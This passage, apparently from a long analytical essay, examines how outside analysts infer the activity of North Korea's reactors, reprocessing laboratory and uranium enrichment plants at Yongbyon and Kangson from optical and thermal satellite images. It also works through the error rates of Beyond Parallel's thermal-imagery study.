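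The amount of plutonium is much less certain. Burkhard and Bridges consider 4 to 6 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a reasonable estimate for the campaign. The reactor was running in January 2022 and did not stop for refueling until August 2024. If the same fuel was inside throughout, 38 North's rate of up to 6 kg a year would allow about 15 kg. North Korea may have reprocessed only part of the fuel, or the old reactor may have run well below full power, but analysts cannot tell which from smoke and trucks.

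Thermal images can help show when the laboratory is active. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Indicates Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Reprocessing Facilities* (2021) compared Landsat images from 5 March, 29 March and 14 April 2021 with one from 8 January. Neither the laboratory nor its steam plant stood out in January, but both did in March and April, when optical images also showed a thin plume from the steam plant. Routine winter heating is a less likely explanation, since January is normally colder than March.

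Beyond Parallel concluded that the heat strongly suggested a reprocessing campaign, but said the laboratory might only be preparing for one. The second possibility deserves more weight than Beyond Parallel gave it. Landsat's thermal pixels are too coarse to separate processing equipment from nearby steam pipes or heated offices, and the same images showed heat at a small metal foundry and at a government building in the adjacent town. In early 2022 Beyond Parallel was more cautious about snow melting on the laboratory's roof. It attributed the melting to the roof's dark color, shelter from the wind and people working inside, because reprocessing would have melted the snow faster and more widely.

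### The light-water reactor starts to discharge water

Nobody outside North Korea has a record of the light-water reactor in normal operation, so analysts have had no baseline. North Korean officials told the American scientist Siegfried Hecker that the reactor would produce 100 MWt and use low-enriched uranium. In such a reactor, water carries heat from the core to a steam generator, the steam drives a turbine, and separate river water, which never touches the core, cools the steam back to liquid. An optical image of the outfall can therefore show that the last part of the cooling system is working, but not that the core contains fuel.

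Construction images help identify the pipes. The building looked complete from the outside by 2013. In images from 2012, 38 North found trenches for a small northern discharge pipe, and in one from March 2013 it traced a larger southern pipe back to the turbine hall. Water came out of the smaller pipe in July, September and October 2022, apparently during short tests.

The pattern changed in October 2023. Lewis and Schmerler, in *North Korea's ELWR Now Appears Operating*, found water coming from the larger pipe in 58 consecutive images over the 73 days from 10 October to 21 December. The images, from Planet, Maxar and Airbus, covered 36 different days, and no more than four days in a row went without one. The pumps must have run for most of that time, although they could have stopped for a few days unnoticed. The 5 MWe reactor stopped for about that long at times in the same year.

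On 4 October, a few days before this run began, a Maxar image showed water but a coarser one from Planet's Dove satellites did not. Either the flow changed between the two images or the Dove image was not sharp enough to show it. Thirty of the 58 later images also came from Doves, and all of them showed water, so the flow was probably larger by then.

The long series is evidence that the cooling system was in sustained use. Lewis and Schmerler went further and concluded that the reactor had likely begun operating in early October, though they also called it "possibly operating". They saw steam over the outfall and at the turbine hall, which is some evidence of heat. 38 North reported no visible release from the turbine hall, so the groups disagreed about what the images showed as well as what it meant. In November the IAEA said only that the flow was consistent with commissioning, the testing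 and early operation of a new reactor.

On 28 October, HotSat-1 took a thermal image of the complex. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) says the image shows limited heat where a working site would be expected to produce it. Planet and Airbus pictures from the same day show water flowing from the light-water reactor, so the pumps may have been moving cold water. But the 5 MWe reactor was probably running by then, and the image apparently shows little heat there either, so conditions that day may just have been poor for detecting heat.

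### Warm water and a cool dome

Temperature soon provided stronger evidence. In December 2023, the IAEA (2023) said that the discharge was warm, which was "indicative" of criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction in the core, but that it could not confirm the reactor's status without access. In its 2024 report, the agency described melting ice in the river and steam over the outflow during a cold spell in mid-December, and said that these showed the reactor had reached criticality. It had become more confident about the same December observations, although it still had no access.

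The light-water reactor could discharge water warmer than the river even when it is not running, because its pumps may draw in water heated by the 5 MWe reactor. 38 North noticed that the older reactor's warm plume drifted along the bank to what may be the newer reactor's intake. However, the HotSat-1 images showed that the light-water reactor's outflow was larger and relatively warmer than the 5 MWe reactor's. Pumping alone could hardly make the water warmer than it was when it left the older reactor, so there was probably another source of heat.

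Unlike the water, the dome over the light-water reactor's core and its turbine hall were much cooler in the thermal images than their counterparts at the 5 MWe reactor. The electrical switchyard was warm. 38 North offered two explanations. The reactor might be starting up at low power, which is normal for a new plant. Or it might not be running at all, and operators might be testing the cooling system with water from a temporary oil-fired heater. In that case, the switchyard could be bringing in power for the tests. Electrical equipment warms up whichever way the current flows, so the switchyard's warmth is consistent with both explanations.

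The cool dome is weaker evidence against operation than 38 North suggests. It doubted that the containment, a protective structure about 0.9 m thick, would greatly reduce the heat visible outside. But if a concrete wall of that thickness conducts 1.5 watts per meter per degree and the inside is 50°C warmer than the outside air, the roof equation from Portsmouth puts the outer surface only about 5°C above the air. The 5 MWe reactor has no containment, so its building should look warmer. The cool turbine hall is harder to reconcile with full power because it has no such wall, so low-power operation fits the images better.

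An oil heater could warm the water for a short test, but this explanation becomes less plausible the longer the warming lasts. Warming one cubic meter of water per second by 5°C takes about 21 MW, which would require burning more than 40 tons of oil a day. The actual flow and temperature rise are uncertain, but a smaller heater would have trouble melting river ice.

SatVu described the images from 23 November and 6 December more confidently than 38 North did, saying they showed thermal activity at both reactors and that the site was operational. Its account does not mention the muted dome, an important omission from a company selling the images.

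### Operation or testing

From March 2024 the water repeatedly stopped and started. The IAEA and 38 North came to interpret this very differently.

| Period | Water at the outfall | IAEA's interpretation | 38 North's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to mid-March 2024 | Almost continuous | Commissioning, with the reactor critical by December | Testing or low-power start-up |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2024 | Off for about a month | Shut down | A pause in testing |
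| Mid-April to August 2024 | On, with interruptions | Intermittent operation during commissioning | Further testing |
| August 2024 to early August 2025 | On and off; accounts differ | Operating about 70 percent of the time | Testing, with long stoppages |
| 9 August to 23 November 2025 | Off, except around 13 November | Likely shut down | Still testing, before loading fuel |

The groups differ partly because they recorded different amounts of flow. 38 North listed stoppages in September and October 2024 and from November 2024 to April 2025. If the water was off for all of those months, the reactor could have run for at most a third of the year, less than half the IAEA's figure. But 38 North's pictures from 9 and 24 December 2024 show water at the outfall, so water must have flowed at times during the longer stoppage.

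They also disagree about what irregular flow means. 38 North took it as a sign that the reactor was still in tests before its first load of fuel. The pattern fits that explanation, but operators also often stop a new reactor after loading fuel to inspect and repair it. Evidence of heat is more useful. On 5 December 2025, Burkhard and Bridges saw melted snow around the outfall and a little melting on the turbine building's roof. Sunlight can melt snow on a dark roof, but that would not explain the melting at the outfall. Without nuclear fuel, North Korea would have needed a large heater to warm the water in both December 2023 and December 2025. It is more likely that the reactor has operated, as the IAEA believes, though its power remains unknown.

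The long stop in 2025 has several possible causes. Burkhard and Bridges last saw water on 8 August. It reappeared on 13 November, stopped for several days and became steady from 24 November. They suggest that North Korea may have removed used fuel during the shutdown, or may do so later. Floods in July and August also broke the dam that keeps the water deep enough for the reactors' cooling systems. The timing makes flood damage a plausible cause, but 38 North thought the flooding did not interrupt the reactors, and the 5 MWe reactor on the same river kept running.

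The reactor probably shut down again after that. The IAEA reported in August 2026 that it had been operating again since the end of April after a hiatus, according to Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Grossi repeated in his November statement that it had been running since April, AsiaOne reported.

If the reactor ran steadily at its design power, it could produce far more plutonium than the older reactor next to it. 38 North cites David Albright, of the Institute for Science and International Security, who estimates about 20 kg a year. His figure is based on the reactor running 70 to 80 percent of the time and making 0.85 grams of plutonium per MWt-day, with a tenth of the total lost. At 75 percent, this gives 100 MWt × 365 days × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 21 kg. Hecker estimates 10 to 15 kg. Burkhard and Bridges do not know the reactor's power,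 so for the period up to August 2025 they say only that the fuel may contain several kilograms.

Even the reactor's type is uncertain. Lewis and Schmerler note that North Korean state media had not mentioned an "experimental light water reactor" since 2012, and that the country announced changes in how it would use its Yongbyon facilities in 2013 and 2015. A different design could change how much plutonium the reactor makes and how easily North Korea could extract it.

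If the newer reactor is a light-water reactor, it probably uses uranium oxide fuel. The laboratory's equipment handles metal fuel from the 5 MWe reactor, so workers would have to change the equipment that cuts up and dissolves the fuel. 38 North thought that construction at the laboratory in 2023 might have been for this purpose. Satellites can record trucks and building materials outside, but inspectors would need to enter the laboratory to see whether North Korea had installed the new equipment.

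## Identifying enrichment plants that give off little heat

North Korea's uranium enrichment plants have no warm outfall or smoking stack, so analysts have less evidence than they do for its reactors and reprocessing laboratory, and have had to rely mainly on the buildings' appearance. They overlooked one plant in the middle of Yongbyon until North Korea showed it to visitors in 2010, and they publicly argued for six years about another at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

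### Low power and small halls

Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units (SWU). Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200 SWU. Gaseous diffusion uses roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so a diffusion plant with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, enough for about 40 kg, would draw about 2.3 MW. A centrifuge plant of the same capacity needs a tenth of that or less, about as much as a large supermarket. Operators keep the centrifuge hall near room temperature, so in a thermal image its roof looks much like that of a heated warehouse.

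The halls are small mainly because a bomb program needs so little capacity. Portsmouth's power use implies a capacity of nearly 8 million SWU a year under 37 hectares of roof, or about 21 SWU per square meter. *Keeping up with the Kangs* (Lair 2026) lists floor areas and capacities for North Korea's halls that work out to only 5 to 9 SWU per square meter. Even at that density, a 2,000-square-meter hall could make enough uranium for two or three bombs a year, and many ordinary factories are larger.

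### The hall at Yongbyon in 2010

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials took three visitors from Stanford University to the fuel fabrication plant at Yongbyon. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, describes looking through an observation window and seeing more than a thousand centrifuges in long, neat rows, where he had expected a few small groups. His hosts said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges and a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. The centrifuges were arranged in six cascades, sets joined by pipes so that the gas becomes more enriched as it passes along. Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for making fuel rods.

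Satellites had photographed the conversion from outside. *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012) reports that the building looked the same in an image from 3 June 2009 as when inspectors had left that April. Workers began replacing the roof and cleaning up the site around the middle of that year, according to 38 North's *Major Development* (2013). By September 2010 the building had a bright blue roof about 120 m long. From above, the work could have been an ordinary renovation. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) explains that no image showed the layout inside because the builders had worked under existing roofs.

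Hecker wrote that the plant had gone "undetected in the middle of the Yongbyon fuel fabrication site". The Institute for Science and International Security released a satellite image of it one day after he described the blue roof, Kyodo News (2010) reported. The institute had suspected an enrichment program and said in October that North Korea could build a pilot plant of 500 to 1,000 centrifuges, but it had not known which building to look at. By contrast, outsiders had already published an image of the light-water reactor that Hecker saw on the same trip. That image came out on 4 November, about six weeks after the first visible work.

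Even during his visit, Hecker could not verify that the plant was running, though his hosts insisted that it was. 38 North later noted that the hosts had called it "operational", which could have meant that it was ready to run rather than running.

The old images did provide evidence of an undisclosed pilot plant. On 4 September 2009 North Korea announced that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. Milonopoulos and colleagues argued that workers could not have gutted and refitted the Yongbyon building in the three months since the June image, so North Korea must have had a pilot plant somewhere else. This assumes the announcement was true, but it would also have been surprising for a country to install 2,000 centrifuges without first practicing on a smaller number.

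### Signs of a centrifuge plant

Once analysts knew of one plant, they could study how it looked from above. They now look for several signs, all of which have other possible explanations.

| Sign | Why an enrichment plant might have it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Long, open hall | Room for rows of centrifuges | Machine shop or warehouse |
| Cooling units | Centrifuges need clean air at a steady temperature | Many factories and laboratories |
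| Generator and fuel tanks | A power cut can damage spinning centrifuges | Any plant with an unreliable supply |
| Walls and checkpoints | Secrecy | Arms factories |
| Apartment blocks inside the fence | Homes for specialists | Common at North Korean factories |
| Trucks | Deliveries of uranium and new centrifuges | Ordinary freight |
| Snow-free roof | Heat inside | Any heated building |

Cooling units helped analysts monitor the known plant for years. 38 North saw vapor rising from them in cold weather and stains spreading across the roof beside them. The IAEA counted their operation among its signs that the plant had been running since early 2012. However, operators would probably keep the air conditioning on even when they were not enriching uranium. The absence of cooling units does not necessarily mean that a plant has shut down, either. Lewis (2021) reported in *Yongbyon Enrichment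 Plant* that all six units were gone in September 2021, but the IAEA saw other indications, which it did not specify, that the plant was still running, possibly with a different cooling system.

Melting snow is more informative when analysts know what is under the roof. Centrifuges enrich uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature, so operators heat it into a gas at feed stations. They need to do this only while the plant is running. 38 North therefore took melted snow above Yongbyon's feed stations as a sign of enrichment, relying on the layout Hecker's group had described. At an unfamiliar site, a bare roof shows only that the building is warm. If a hall is 20°C inside and its roof conducts heat as Portsmouth's did, the roof's outer surface would be just above freezing when the outside air is −5°C, so snow would melt regardless of what the hall contained.

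Looking for shipments in satellite images has been little help. 38 North calculated that the Yongbyon plant at full capacity would receive 20 to 30 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride a year and ship out about as many. Operators would also have to replace 200 to 400 worn-out centrifuges. 38 North found no image of either kind of shipment and suggested that the plant had enriched less uranium than it could have. The lack of images is weak evidence, because shipments are easy to miss. If there were 50 cylinder movements a year, and each left a cylinder in the open for one hour of a ten-hour working day, an analyst with 50 daytime images taken at random would have only an even chance of catching one. If North Korea uses a larger type of cylinder, it would need only a few deliveries a year.

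Satellites get their best view of a plant's interior before the roof goes on. In 2013 North Korea added a second hall beside the first at its gas centrifuge plant. An image from 10 June shows the new hall's bare concrete floor, divided into sections 9, 93 and 18 m long. A roof covered the floor by August, when *Recent Doubling of Floor Space at North Korean Gas Centrifuge Plant* (Albright and Avagyan, 2013) described the expansion.

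Analysts cannot reliably estimate the number of centrifuges from floor area unless they know how closely the operators pack them. In 2021 Lewis estimated that a new annex of about 1,000 square meters would hold 1,000 centrifuges, at roughly the spacing Hecker had seen. In January 2025 state media published photographs from inside a plant that Lewis took to be Yongbyon. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, then put the number in the annex at 1,968.

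### The argument over Kangson

In spring 2018, news reports said that American intelligence knew of a secret North Korean enrichment plant called Kangson. Kangson is an old name for Chollima, a steelmaking town outside Pyongyang with many large industrial buildings. The podcast *North Korea's New Old Enrichment Site* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy, 2018) describes how Lewis's team searched the town. The researchers watched every video they could find of North Korean leaders visiting the steelworks and the tile factory, worked out where each scene was filmed, and crossed those buildings off their list, which left one large building.

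*Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (The Diplomat, July 2018) made the site's location public. It described a hall of about 110 by 50 m inside a wall one kilometer long, with apartment blocks, regular truck traffic and a monument of the kind that often marks a leader's visit. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the hall's roof was free of snow while nearby roofs were white. An image from April 2002 showed the hall under construction, with no sign of a basement.

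These signs would have been much less convincing without the leaked name. Suppose one of 50 large factories is an enrichment plant, and one in ten of the others also has a wall, housing, trucks and a warm roof. About five ordinary factories would then match the description, so an analyst who picked a match at random would be right only about one time in six. The name narrowed the search to one town, the videos ruled out most of its large buildings, and a US government source confirmed the location to The Diplomat. The Diplomat presented the building as an enrichment plant, but Lewis said his team could not tell whether it was one, only that it was suitable and had "no obvious inconsistencies".

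38 North published two detailed objections. The first, *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018), argued that the site was too exposed. It was 1.4 km from a major highway and had an ordinary factory gate and no checkpoint on the access road. A missile factory two miles away was much better guarded, and nuclear plants at Yongbyon sat behind several rings of checkpoints. The article suggested that Kangson was probably an extension of the missile factory.

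Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, argued in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) that Kangson more likely made centrifuge parts. He could not find the air-conditioning units that were visible at Yongbyon and at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that used the same type of centrifuge. The windows suggested a second floor, which he thought an unlikely place for centrifuges because their concrete pads weigh hundreds of kilograms. The site also seemed to lack workshops for maintaining centrifuges, and governments watching it had reported no deliveries of uranium hexafluoride.

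Lewis had thought the plant might have been operating as early as 2003 because its roof was bare in winter. Heinonen also pointed out that snow was already melting there in January 2003, when workers were still building the interior. Heaters for the workers could have melted it.

### What North Korea's photographs settled

In February 2024, workers began building an annex along the back of Kangson's main hall. In early March, before the annex had a roof, satellites photographed walls for ten rooms, each about 11 by 9 m. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) judged the rooms "not suitable for a centrifuge hall" and expected them to be used for storage, workshops or offices. By the end of March, tarpaulins covered the whole project.

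On 13 September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reported that its analysts and Lewis's center had matched the photographs to Kangson and its recent expansion. Lewis and Lair count 24 cascades in the main hall and 12 in the annex. Either the builders left out or removed the walls between the rooms, or 38 North misread what it saw. Even an image taken before the roof goes on can mislead, because the builders may change the interior later.

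State media did not say where Kim was, and Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* found experts still divided between Kangson, Yongbyon and a third site. The IAEA's wording later became firmer. In August 2024 it had said only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant. In June 2025 Grossi called it the "Kangson enrichment plant", and in September 2026 he referred to its "ongoing operation". A small doubt remains because no inspector has been inside, but the interior photographs fit the construction images, and no other explanation now accounts for both as well.

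Several of the objections therefore proved unreliable, since North Korea had put a lightly guarded enrichment plant near a highway. The missing air conditioning is harder to explain. Grossi mentioned Kangson's "cooling capacity" in March 2026, so operators may have added cooling equipment after 2020, or the equipment may have been less conspicuous than Yongbyon's.

Early estimates of Kangson's output also look too high. In 2018 an American intelligence source told The Diplomat that the plant made twice as much enriched uranium as Yongbyon, while Kangson's floor area suggested about 20 percent more. Lewis and Lair now estimate annual output of highly enriched uranium at 73 kg for Kangson's main hall and 86 kg for the two halls that Yongbyon had in 2018. They assume that every centrifuge performs equally well, which photographs cannot confirm.

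The photographs also don't show when a plant starts. The IAEA saw indications that the Kangson annex began operating in January 2026, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). By then, the photographs of centrifuges at the annex were 16 months old.

### A second plant at Yongbyon

Kangson gave analysts a second model to compare new buildings with, and they soon needed it for one at Yongbyon. On 9 December 2024 a satellite photographed a grid of freshly dug holes northeast of the site's reprocessing laboratory. By late January workers had demolished an old building between two groups of holes, which showed that the holes were foundations for the pillars of one large structure. A security wall was going up around it. The frame was in place on 30 March 2025, and by 10 April a roof covered the central part, 38 North reported. Analysts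 thus had only a few weeks to see the floor plan, and a cloudy month could have hidden it for most of that time.

The new building at Yongbyon looked very much like the one at Kangson. Both have a large central hall with smaller rooms along the sides and ends. Lewis and Lair measured the new hall at about 95 by 24 m and compared it with the 93 m halls at Kahuta and in the older Yongbyon plant. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan, who directed Kahuta, had supplied North Korea with centrifuge technology, so one would expect the halls to be about the same length if North Korea copied his design. 38 North gives the new building's outside dimensions as 120 by 47 m, compared with 116 by 47 m at Kangson. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) gives a width for Kangson that is 5 m greater, so these measurements are approximate.

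A close match in shape to Kangson is stronger evidence than a fence or a warm roof, because few other buildings would have the same hall length, side rooms and overall size. But the match is no more reliable than the identification of Kangson as an enrichment plant. If Kangson were a machine shop, the new building would probably be one too.

The building's exterior was finished by June 2025. By 2 April 2026 Beyond Parallel could see cooling units, fuel tanks, a probable standby generator and a line of pylons bringing power from the north. Vehicles and groups of people suggested work was continuing inside. Beyond Parallel found the location puzzling because the existing centrifuge halls are almost 2 km to the south. It also warned against calling any North Korean site nuclear without an inspection, and cited the suspected site at Kumchang-ni, which American inspectors visited in 1999.

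Kim visited a new enrichment plant on 3 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* notes that state media again withheld the location. Five days later, the IAEA said the layout in the photographs was consistent with the new Yongbyon building, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026). After comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction, the agency identified the plant as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant in a report dated 28 August and put its capacity at up to 28 cascades on two floors. Heinonen had doubted that Kangson was an enrichment plant because he thought operators would not put centrifuges on an upper floor, but that reasoning evidently does not hold for North Korea.

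Financial News (2026) reported that the agency could not confirm how many centrifuges the building contains, how well they perform or how much they run. Outside estimates of the number of centrifuges differ by a factor of two. Lair's table gives 28 cascades of 164 centrifuges, or 4,592 in total, which could make about 85 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. VERTIC, a London group that studies how to verify treaties, also counts 28 cascades but about 9,184 centrifuges, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. If those machines were equally capable, they could make about 170 kg a year.

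The hall's floor space fits VERTIC's higher count better than the lower one. Two floors of 95 by 24 m have a total area of 4,560 square meters. With VERTIC's count, each centrifuge would have about 0.5 square meters, within the range of 0.43 to 0.76 that Lair gives for North Korea's other halls. With the lower count, each would have about one square meter, which would be unusually loose spacing. These figures assume that both floors extend the full length and width of the hall, which the photographs may not show.

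The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that VERTIC estimates the country's total enrichment capacity at about 90,900 SWU a year, enough to produce roughly 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium annually. This is the upper limit for the known plants if they run at full capacity, and it excludes any undiscovered plants.

### The extension of autumn 2026

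In mid-September 2026 workers began another addition, this one to the original Yongbyon plant. Grossi said on 18 November that its exterior was complete by late October. Lair describes it as L-shaped and 8 to 10 m wide. It covers the main entrance and the granite steps that Hecker climbed in 2010.

Lair and his colleagues think the extension is probably for centrifuges. The plant already seems to have enough control rooms, and images taken during construction show none of the small rooms that offices would need. The space is also slightly larger than the Kangson annex, where North Korea installed 12 cascades. If the extension holds the same number, it would add about 37 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. But its position next to the control and support areas is awkward for centrifuges, and Lair accepts that it could be for storage, offices or new equipment.

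The lack of interior walls is weaker evidence than Lair suggests. The Kangson annex had walls for small rooms in March 2024, yet it apparently held centrifuges by September. Builders could also add walls to an open space after the roof is on. New cooling units beside the extension would make centrifuges more likely, though offices and electronic equipment need cooling too.

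## How often the method is right

Lair's reading of the new extension covers only one building, and nobody outside North Korea can yet check it. To learn how often such readings are right, analysts have to compare many of them with what the plants were actually doing. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, a three-part study published in 2024, is one of the few public attempts to do this with thermal images.

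### Twenty-nine Landsat images

The study covers the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024. Beyond Parallel chose one daytime Landsat 8 or 9 image for each month and calculated surface temperatures from it. It then normalized the temperatures, rescaling each image so that analysts could compare a roof in January with the same roof in July. Finally, it checked whether the plants that looked warm were the ones that other sources described as running. Those sources were the IAEA, Beyond Parallel's interviewees, and the UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2024.

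The study counts 29 images, two more than one a month would make, and does not explain the difference. Its results for the two reactors also leave out some months.

| Result at the reactors | Months |
|---|---|
| Strong signal, at least one reactor reportedly running | 8 |
| Weak signal, at least one reactor reportedly running | 7 |
| No distinguishable signal, at least one reactor reportedly running | 1 |
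| Weak or no signal during a reported interruption | 3 |
| Not placed in any group | 8 |

If a reactor was running in every month except the three with interruptions, the images gave a strong signal in 8 months out of 24, or one third. Among only the months that the study sorted, the share is 8 out of 16. Either way, an analyst relying on one Landsat image a month would have missed a running reactor at least half the time. One third is probably closer to the truth. The study's first part shows an image from 13 March 2024, one of the unsorted months, in which neither reactor stands out, yet the IAEA reported that the light-water reactor had been discharging water almost continuously until the middle of that month.

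According to Beyond Parallel, the misses most likely occurred because Landsat is not sensitive enough. The choice of image also matters. For January 2022, the study used an image from 11 January that showed only a very weak signal at the 5 MWe reactor, but Beyond Parallel had earlier found warm, open water at the reactor's outfall in images from 27 January and 4 February. Landsat passes every eight days, so a month can bring several clear images. If each independently has a one-in-three chance of showing a strong signal, the chance that at least one does is 56 percent with two images and 70 percent with three.

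### Zero false positives in three months

Most importantly, the study reports no false positives, meaning no strong signal while the reactors were off. Beyond Parallel concludes that if a future image shows a strong signal, analysts can reasonably infer that the reactors are running, even without other information.

Three interruptions without a false positive are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n idle images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 63 percent for three images. Even if an idle reactor gave a strong signal more than half the time, three images in a row without one would not be very surprising.

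It is also doubtful that all three images show an idle reactor. The image from 27 September 2023 is the best supported, because it falls within a shutdown that the IAEA also reported. The second image dates from 11 November 2022, but the UN panel put that interruption in mid-November, and water was still leaving the outfall on 2 November. The third is from 17 April 2023. Cooling water had stopped by early April, resumed on 12 April and stopped again on 20 April, so it was apparently flowing when the satellite passed. If the reactor was running that day, the weak signal was a false negative. (The study once gives the year as 2022, but it cites a 2023 source and lists April 2022 among the months with a strong signal.) The upper limit rises to 78 percent without the April image, and to 95 percent with only the September image.

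Beyond Parallel's *Yongbyon’s Status during the Trump-Kim Summits* applied the same method to 2018 and 2019. The 5 MWe reactor was shut down from December 2018, and none of the five usable images from then until May 2019 showed a strong signal at either reactor. Adding these to the original three idle images lowers the upper limit to 31 percent, or to 39 percent if September 2023 is the only one of the three that counts. But the study also found no strong signal in three images from spring 2018, when the reactor was running. Cloud left no usable image in 6 of the 14 months the study examined.

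Beyond Parallel could have run a larger test with its own data. The light-water reactor did not start up until October 2023, so it was idle for the first 21 months of the main study. If its building had never shown a strong signal in those months, there would be much better evidence against false positives. But the study lists strong signals at "either or both" reactors without specifying which, so readers cannot count each reactor's signals separately.

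Some of the eight strong signals are open to question. In December 2022 and December 2023, part of the signal was warm water in the river, which Beyond Parallel took as a sign of reactor discharge. In January 2022 the river just south of the reactors was also warm, but Beyond Parallel attributed this to rocks and sand that low water had exposed to the sun. These interpretations may well all be right, since optical images showed rocks in that spot and other sources reported the reactors running in both Decembers. However, the analysts needed this other evidence to tell reactor discharge from sun-warmed rocks and sand.

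### What the thermal images were checked against

Beyond Parallel compared its thermal results with accounts that also depend on satellite images. The IAEA has no access to Yongbyon, so it relies heavily on commercial optical and radar images, and it usually infers that the 5 MWe reactor is running from the flow of cooling water. The study therefore mostly measures how often thermal images agree with other satellite images. That is still useful, because optical images of churning water and thermal images of a warm roof are unlikely to give the same false result on the same day.

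A monthly account also doesn't reliably show whether the reactor was running when an image was taken. If the eleven short stops at the 5 MWe reactor between August 2023 and August 2024 averaged three days, they and the long one kept it off for almost 60 days, or about one day in six. Some images from months that the study treats as operating may therefore show an idle reactor. The study would have counted such an image as correct if the sun produced a strong signal, and as a miss if the signal was weak, even though the weak signal was accurate. Beyond Parallel acknowledges this problem, but its claim of no false positives does not allow for it.

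### Signals that follow the seasons

The study's third part applies the same method to the Yongbyon centrifuge plant and the reprocessing laboratory. According to the UN panel, the centrifuge plant operated continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024, yet Beyond Parallel found a strong signal in only 12 months and a weak or barely distinguishable one in 14. The laboratory had a strong signal in 16 months and a weak one in 10. June 2023 is missing from both lists.

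Sorting the months by season shows a pattern that the study does not mention.

| Site | Strong signals, March to November | Strong signals, December to February |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing laboratory | 16 of 18 months | 0 of 8 months |
| Centrifuge plant | 12 of 18 months | 0 of 8 months |
| Reactors | 6 of 19 months | 2 of 8 months |

None of the strong months at the centrifuge plant or the laboratory fell in winter. If strong months occurred at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500 for the plant, which had 12 of them, and about 1 in 35,000 for the laboratory. A heated building should stand out most in winter. The most likely explanation is sunlight. Both sites have dark roofs, and the laboratory also sits in a valley that traps warm air. On three of the dates Beyond Parallel chose as examples of strong signals at both plants, farm fields along the river also appeared warm.

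Sunlight does not fully explain the results, because the midday sun is higher in mid-February than in mid-November, yet both plants were strong in both Novembers and weak in all three Februaries. Snow covering the dark roofs could account for this. Beyond Parallel says that normalizing the temperatures effectively removes the influence of the seasons, but rescaling a whole image cannot correct for surfaces that respond differently to the sun. If a dark roof is 12°C warmer than the scene average in June and 3°C warmer in January, subtracting each month's average still leaves a 9°C difference between the two months.

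The laboratory's signal may still contain some real information. The UN panel and the IAEA reported smoke or steam-plant activity from April to October 2022 and from June to August 2023. The signal was strong in all nine of those months for which the study gives a result. It was also strong in 7 of the 17 other months, including October 2023, November 2023 and March 2024, when the IAEA had not seen the steam plant operate since late August 2023. If a strong signal is meant to show that the laboratory is processing material, those three months look like false positives. A fairer comparison uses only April to October, when the sun is strong anyway. In that part of the year, the signal was strong in all nine months with reported activity and in two of the four without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but four months without reported activity are too few to establish it.

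The seasonal effect has probably misled analysts once. In its study of the Trump-Kim summits, Beyond Parallel reported increasingly concentrated warmth at Yongbyon after the Hanoi summit failed in February 2019, and concluded that this "suggests a restart of all operations". Its images showed the warming at the laboratory between February and May, with no strong signal at the reactors. The IAEA saw no sign of the 5 MWe reactor running again until July 2021, and its list of the laboratory's operating periods includes none in 2019. Spring sunshine on dark roofs would produce the same warming. Beyond Parallel mentions the roofs and the valley as possible causes in the body of the study, but not in its main findings.

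The reactors' signals do not follow the seasons in this way, which supports the claim about them. At the centrifuge plant, the false positive rate is unknown because the plant never stopped during the study. The plant gave no strong signal in any of the eight usable images from 2018 and 2019, although it was reportedly running then too. None of those images was from July to November, the months with most of the strong signals in the later study.

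### What one signal is worth

To judge what a signal means, an analyst needs both error rates and an estimate, made before seeing the image, of how likely the plant is to be running. For example, a running reactor might give a strong signal in a third of images and an idle one in 5 percent. The first figure comes from the 24 presumed operating months at Yongbyon, and the second is an assumption. In 200 images, half of running reactors and half of idle ones, about 33 of the running reactors and 5 of the idle ones would show a strong signal. A reactor with a strong signal would therefore have about an 87 percent chance of running. Of the 162 images without a strong signal, 67 would show running reactors, so the chance after such an image would be about 41 percent, not much below the initial 50 percent.

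The value of a strong signal depends heavily on the false positive rate. The table covers several false positive rates, including the two upper limits from the Yongbyon images, all with a detection rate of one third.

| False positive rate | Starting at 50%, after a strong signal | Starting at 50%, after no strong signal | Starting at 10%, after a strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 41% | 43% |
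| 20% | 63% | 45% | 16% |
| 31% | 52% | 49% | 11% |
| 63% | 35% | 64% | 6% |

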